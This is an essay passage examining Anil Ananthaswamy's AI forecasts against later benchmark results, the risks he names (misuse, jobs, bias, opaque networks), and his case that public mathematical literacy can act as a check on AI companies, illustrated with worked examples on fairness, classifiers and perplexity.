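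Nobody had worked out how to train spiking neural networks at scale. One reason is that a spike is an abrupt jump, so backpropagation has no usable slope to follow. The same problem held back the perceptron. Today's chips could also cause lock-in in this case, because the savings from spiking networks depend on different hardware.

### How the forecasts have fared

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how widely useful AI agents have become. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good, meaning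 that a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects.

By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, which made four doublings in thirteen months. "Nowhere close" was believable when agents failed 97 projects in 100, but within a year it had become hard to defend for anyone who defines AGI by the range of paid work a system can do. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, calls the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

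The index leaves out much remote work, though. Its designers excluded projects that involve working with a client, and the final set covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork. The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The index also does not test whether a model can apply an abstraction in a new domain, so a defender of Ananthaswamy's December remark can still say that he meant something the index does not measure.

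His caution was typical of the time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had guessed that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, about 28 years later than it did.

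Todd had argued early in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so his conclusion supports his earlier view, but he lists his own errors, and most of them were too cautious. Ananthaswamy gave no percentages or dates, so his remarks can't be scored in the same way. The slow view has held up on one point. Todd finds no large effect on employment or economic output so far, so "something quite transformative" has not yet happened to the economy.

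All this concerns technical hype, which is about what the systems can do, whereas financial hype is about what the companies are worth. Either can occur without the other. Hao's remark on the panel that Altman raises money with "no viable business model" was about finance. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July, though revenue is not profit. AI shares nevertheless fell in the autumn of 2026.

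Ananthaswamy's November forecast is the hardest to score because it depends on whether the systems of 2026 are scaled-up language models or already contain the breakthroughs he was waiting for. Todd attributes progress to training on text, reinforcement learning (in which a model tries problems and the training rewards success), extra computation while the model answers, and software that lets the model use tools and work in stages. All four existed before November 2025, and Ananthaswamy had lectured on reasoning models the month before, so he almost certainly didn't count them among the breakthroughs to come.

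If "scaling" means only more text and bigger networks, as his question "scaling what?" suggests, he was probably right that it would not be enough. Fable 5's score in July was partly due to a second agent that inspected the work critically and sent it back for correction, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. It also had a budget of up to $150 per project, against $50 for its rivals. But he objected to language models as such, and systems built around them have since gone much further than he expected, including producing new mathematical proofs. Public evidence suggests that most of this progress came from known methods. However, the companies do not publish their full designs, and his forecast would look very good if there had been an unannounced advance as important as the transformer. Running the newest model in the set-up of October 2025, and the models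 of 2025 in the newest set-up, would at least show how much of the gain came from the model itself.

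## The risks he names and why he wants the public to learn the mathematics

Most of the dangers Ananthaswamy lists do not depend on how soon general intelligence arrives. In April 2025 Rangaswami asked him what counts as safe AI, and whether safety depends on the user, the industry or the software. He answered "all of the above". He wrote that AI differs from earlier technologies such as the internet in the "unprecedented scale and speed" with which it will enter almost everything people do. He also considers it easier to misuse and its workings hard to interpret. When the conversation turned to 2030, he added job losses. When the astrophysicist Ethan Siegel asked him about energy in an earlier written interview for Big Think, he called the power that generative AI needs "an extremely serious concern".

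### Misuse, jobs and bias

His example of misuse is the deepfake, a fabricated picture, recording or video of a real person. He wrote that the barriers for "bad actors" are much lower than in the past. A convincing forgery once took skill and time, but now almost anyone can make one from a few photographs or a short recording. He wrote that safe use depends on the abilities developers build into a system, how people use it, and the safeguards of the industries that deploy it. Those safeguards do little against someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer.

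He worries about opaque networks because he thinks some kinds of safety depend on reading how a system reaches its decisions. If a bank writes a rule that refuses loans to people whose debts exceed 40% of their income, anyone can read it and object. If the bank trains a neural network on past loans instead, whatever rule the network follows is spread over all its weights. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside one, as Anthropic's study of false answers about people showed, but this takes far more work than reading a rule.

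On jobs, he expected AI and robots to take the "low hanging fruits" first, such as easily automated cognitive tasks, basic coding and simple manual labour. He thought AI would "empower and disrupt in equal measure", but he gave no figures. In a 2026 review of AI forecasts, Todd found no large effect on employment so far. A small overall effect can still hide losses in particular occupations, and the kinds of work Ananthaswamy named are the first place to look for them.

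He also talks about bias, which he traces to the data a system learns from. Developers assume that their training examples represent the cases the system will handle later. He told Siegel that an image system trained only on white faces could not generate the face of someone from China or India, because its training data contained no such patterns. A system can also pick up a spurious correlation, a pattern that happens to hold only in the training data. On the Breaking Math podcast, he added that the choice of algorithm can also cause bias.

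The mathematician Cathy O'Neil places more emphasis on the people who set up the system. She calls an algorithm "an opinion embedded in math" because somebody has to choose the historical data and the definition of success. When she cooks for her family, for example, the data are the ingredients in the kitchen and the time she has, and she judges afterwards whether the dinner succeeded.

Decisions about bail show why the definition matters. Alexandra Chouldechova worked out the mathematics in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), and some invented numbers illustrate it. Take two groups of 1,000 defendants. In group A 500 would commit another offence if released, and in group B 200 would. A program flags 60% of these future offenders in each group, which is 300 people in A and 120 in B. Its flags are also equally reliable, in that 60% of the people it flags in each group really would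 offend. It must therefore flag 500 people in A and 200 in B, which means 200 mistaken flags in A and 80 in B. As a share of the people who would not have offended, that is

A: 200 / 500 = 40%, B: 80 / 800 = 10%.

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to stay in jail as one in the other group. If the two groups offend at different rates and the program sometimes flags harmless people, no adjustment can make all three percentages equal across the groups. This is true even if the data and the algorithm have no faults. Arithmetic is enough to find the conflict, but a court or legislature has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

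### Extinction, and machines that are wrong about themselves

In the published transcripts, Ananthaswamy does not give a view on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. When they hosted him, Carroll mentioned in his introduction that some people fear a superintelligent AI taking over the world, and Keating opened by asking whether AI's success might lock people into "the wrong future for humanity". Neither then asked him about extinction, so his silence is not evidence that he dismisses or accepts the danger.

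According to the Bangalore Literature Festival's account of his panel with Karen Hao, he was concerned and nervous about how AI might develop, and occasionally terrified. The blogger who wrote the account was paraphrasing him and gave no reason for these feelings, so he may have had in mind any of the dangers above or something else.

Ananthaswamy thinks engineers are close to building machines that model themselves. He told Keating that he expected machines that work as people do to be prone to psychosis too, and said, "I don't even want to imagine where that will go."

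Suppose a warehouse robot wrongly predicts that its arm is folded. It may drive through a narrow gap with the arm sticking out, and if a worker asks, it will report that the arm is folded. Someone who doubts the date a chatbot gives for a battle can look it up, but the robot may be the only source of information about its arm's position. Engineers can add a separate sensor or a wall camera if they have anticipated that error.

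### Society as gatekeeper

Ananthaswamy mainly proposes dealing with AI's risks by having more people learn how it works. He made this proposal in *Why Machines Learn*, an episode of the Breaking Math Podcast released on 16 July 2024, the day his book came out. He said that as he watched big companies become the technology's gatekeepers, he felt a need for "a layer of society" outside them that understands it with some mathematical rigour. He named science communicators, journalists, policymakers and teachers, and added, "we need society to become gatekeepers also". At the end of the episode, he said that outsiders have to understand AI well enough to question its builders and hold them accountable, and that he did not see how they could do so without some of the mathematics.

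The argument starts from decisions that machines already make. The publisher's summary of Ananthaswamy's *Why Machines Learn* lists mortgage approvals, cancer diagnoses and bail. These are mostly jobs for classifiers rather than chatbots, and many classifiers are far simpler than a language model. Some lending and bail tools use only a short list of inputs with one weight each, so a person who knows school algebra can check the whole calculation.

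He then argues that the limits of such systems are visible in the mathematics. In an example he gave Carroll, a perceptron that has learned to tell cats from dogs treats a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels as a point in a million-dimensional space. Through training, it has found a hyperplane, a flat surface with the cats on one side and the dogs on the other. If someone shows it a horse, it can only check which side of the hyperplane the point is on, so it calls the horse a cat or a dog.

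Carroll suggested adding a third category for horses, and Ananthaswamy agreed that this was possible. But then a goat would have to be a cat, a dog or a horse. A confidence score does not solve the problem either. Many classifiers convert the weighted sum, z, into a probability:

probability of "cat" = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the point representing the horse is far on the cats' side of the boundary, with z = 4, the program reports a 98% probability that the horse is a cat. That figure depends on how far the point is from the boundary, and the program doesn't check whether the picture resembles anything in its training data. A hospital buying a program that sorts tumours into two types should therefore ask how it handles a tumour of a third type.

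Ananthaswamy told Breaking Math that the mathematics makes the sources of bias obvious in a way that plain language cannot. Anyone can understand his horse story without equations, but the equations become useful when somebody proposes a remedy. The formula shows why the confidence score fails as a safeguard, while a person who knows only the story might accept it as one.

He also thinks the mathematics is within reach, and said on Breaking Math that what people learn in the last year of school or the first year of university is enough to appreciate what is happening in AI. Many adults never learned that much, and he conceded that it is not easy. His proposal is more plausible for the journalists and policymakers he named than for the whole public. Hodgson, in *Goats, sports cars and game shows*, a review of the book for Physics World, thinks society as a whole needs something less demanding,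 a basic appreciation of how AI works. People who take AI for an all-powerful brain, he argues, will either misuse it or dismiss it when it disappoints them.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

A made-up policy, not one that Ananthaswamy has discussed, makes a good trial of his argument. Suppose lawmakers want to stop companies from building AI above a certain level of ability until they can show adequate safeguards. An adviser suggests measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

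perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N ).

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next. If each probability is 1/4, each logarithm is −ln 4, so the average is also −ln 4 and the perplexity is exp(ln 4) = 4. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Better prediction means lower perplexity, down to a minimum of 1. Perplexity is the exponential of the training error used in the "The dog ate my homework" example, so an error of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.

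A reader who can follow the formula can see that its only inputs are a model's predictions of existing text. A system can become more capable without lowering its perplexity through training on problems with checkable answers, extra computation while answering, and the use of tools. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models in those ways.

Companies could also manipulate the measure with one line of arithmetic. If a company averaged its model's probabilities with equal probabilities for every token in a 100,000-token vocabulary, the probability of a typical correct token would fall by almost half. A perplexity of 4 would become nearly 8, making the model look much weaker. But the tokens would keep the same ranking, so a program that always picks the most likely one would give the same answers. An inspector would have to examine the original network to notice.

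Even honest companies could report figures that can't be compared, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 4. Another gives the passage the same probability but splits it into 100 tokens. Its perplexity is 4² = 16, although it predicts the passage equally well. A workable rule would need to specify the test text and require companies to measure the error per character.

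The formula can't tell regulators where to set the limit, because nobody can calculate from a perplexity of, say, 5 whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Regulators would also need experiments and a judgement about acceptable risk. Still, the case mostly supports Ananthaswamy's view, because a lawmaker who didn't know the mathematics would have to take the adviser's word, or a company's, that the limit would work.

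### Unexplained networks and concentrated power

One of Ananthaswamy's own remarks poses a difficulty for his argument. Older theory held that a model with too many parameters will overfit, meaning that it learns the random quirks of its training data and does badly on new data. For example, a curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points but may swing wildly between them. Neural networks have enormous numbers of parameters but still generalise well, at least to new data of the same kind. He told Breaking Math that theory had not explained this, and that his book ends with this unsolved problem, which one researcher called "terra incognita".

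In December 2025 he told Keating that there was still no consensus. One idea is that training itself favours simpler solutions, so that a network behaves as though it had fewer parameters. He added that hardly anyone had pursued hints of the same behaviour in older methods, because everybody assumed that having too many parameters was a mistake. Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues had illustrated the puzzle in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2016). They took image networks that did well on new photographs and retrained them on photographs with random labels. The networks learned those labels perfectly, which they could have done only by memorising them. The number of parameters therefore does not show whether a network has found a real pattern.

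If specialists can't explain why these networks succeed, a year of calculus won't enable a journalist to predict when they will fail. The best reply is that gatekeepers can do without a complete theory. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and regulators approve drugs mainly on the results of trials. Gatekeepers can likewise insist on tests with new data from the place where a system will be used, and distrust any company that guarantees good results on unfamiliar cases. But for that, they need to learn statistics and the design of experiments more than backpropagation.

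Mathematics can also mislead people who take a proof further than it goes. Ananthaswamy likes to tell how Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single layer of neurons cannot solve a problem called XOR. The neuron must output 1 for the points (1,0) and (0,1), and −1 for (0,0) and (1,1). That requires

w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, but b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, which is a contradiction. The proof is correct, but Minsky and Papert also hinted, without proof, that extra layers would not help. Networks with more layers solve XOR easily, but many researchers believed the hint, and work on neural networks nearly stopped in the 1970s. Ananthaswamy similarly suggested without proof, though he hedged, that there are things language models can never discover because they are trained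 to predict the next token.

Hao's objection is about power. At the Bangalore festival she said that a tiny group of technology executives with a narrow view of the world can make dozens of decisions an hour that affect billions of people. She thinks replacing Altman would not change that, because someone else would inherit the same position. She described the companies as empires that gain economic and political power by dispossessing the majority, and urged the audience to challenge them through regulation and protest. She also said that two Indian coal plants due for retirement were staying open to meet the expected demand for electricity from data centres. Learning linear algebra would not in itself give people living near those plants a say in whether they close.

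Ananthaswamy can reply that regulation needs people who understand what they are regulating. If legislators based a limit on perplexity without knowing how easily a company can inflate it, the limit would restrain nobody. Maximilian Kasy, an Oxford economist, combines the two concerns in his book *The Means of Prediction*. The book explains how AI works and argues for democratic control over its objectives, according to the Stone Center's (2025) introduction to an interview with him. Kasy defines AI as automated decision-making that maximises "some measurable reward". A citizen who understands this can ask who chose the reward, which is close to O'Neil's question about the definition of success.

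Hao's argument is still stronger on one practical point. The general mathematics is public, but the companies own the training data, the weights and many of the test results. An outsider who knows exactly how a lending network could go wrong cannot check whether a particular bank's network does unless the bank agrees to an inspection or the law requires one.
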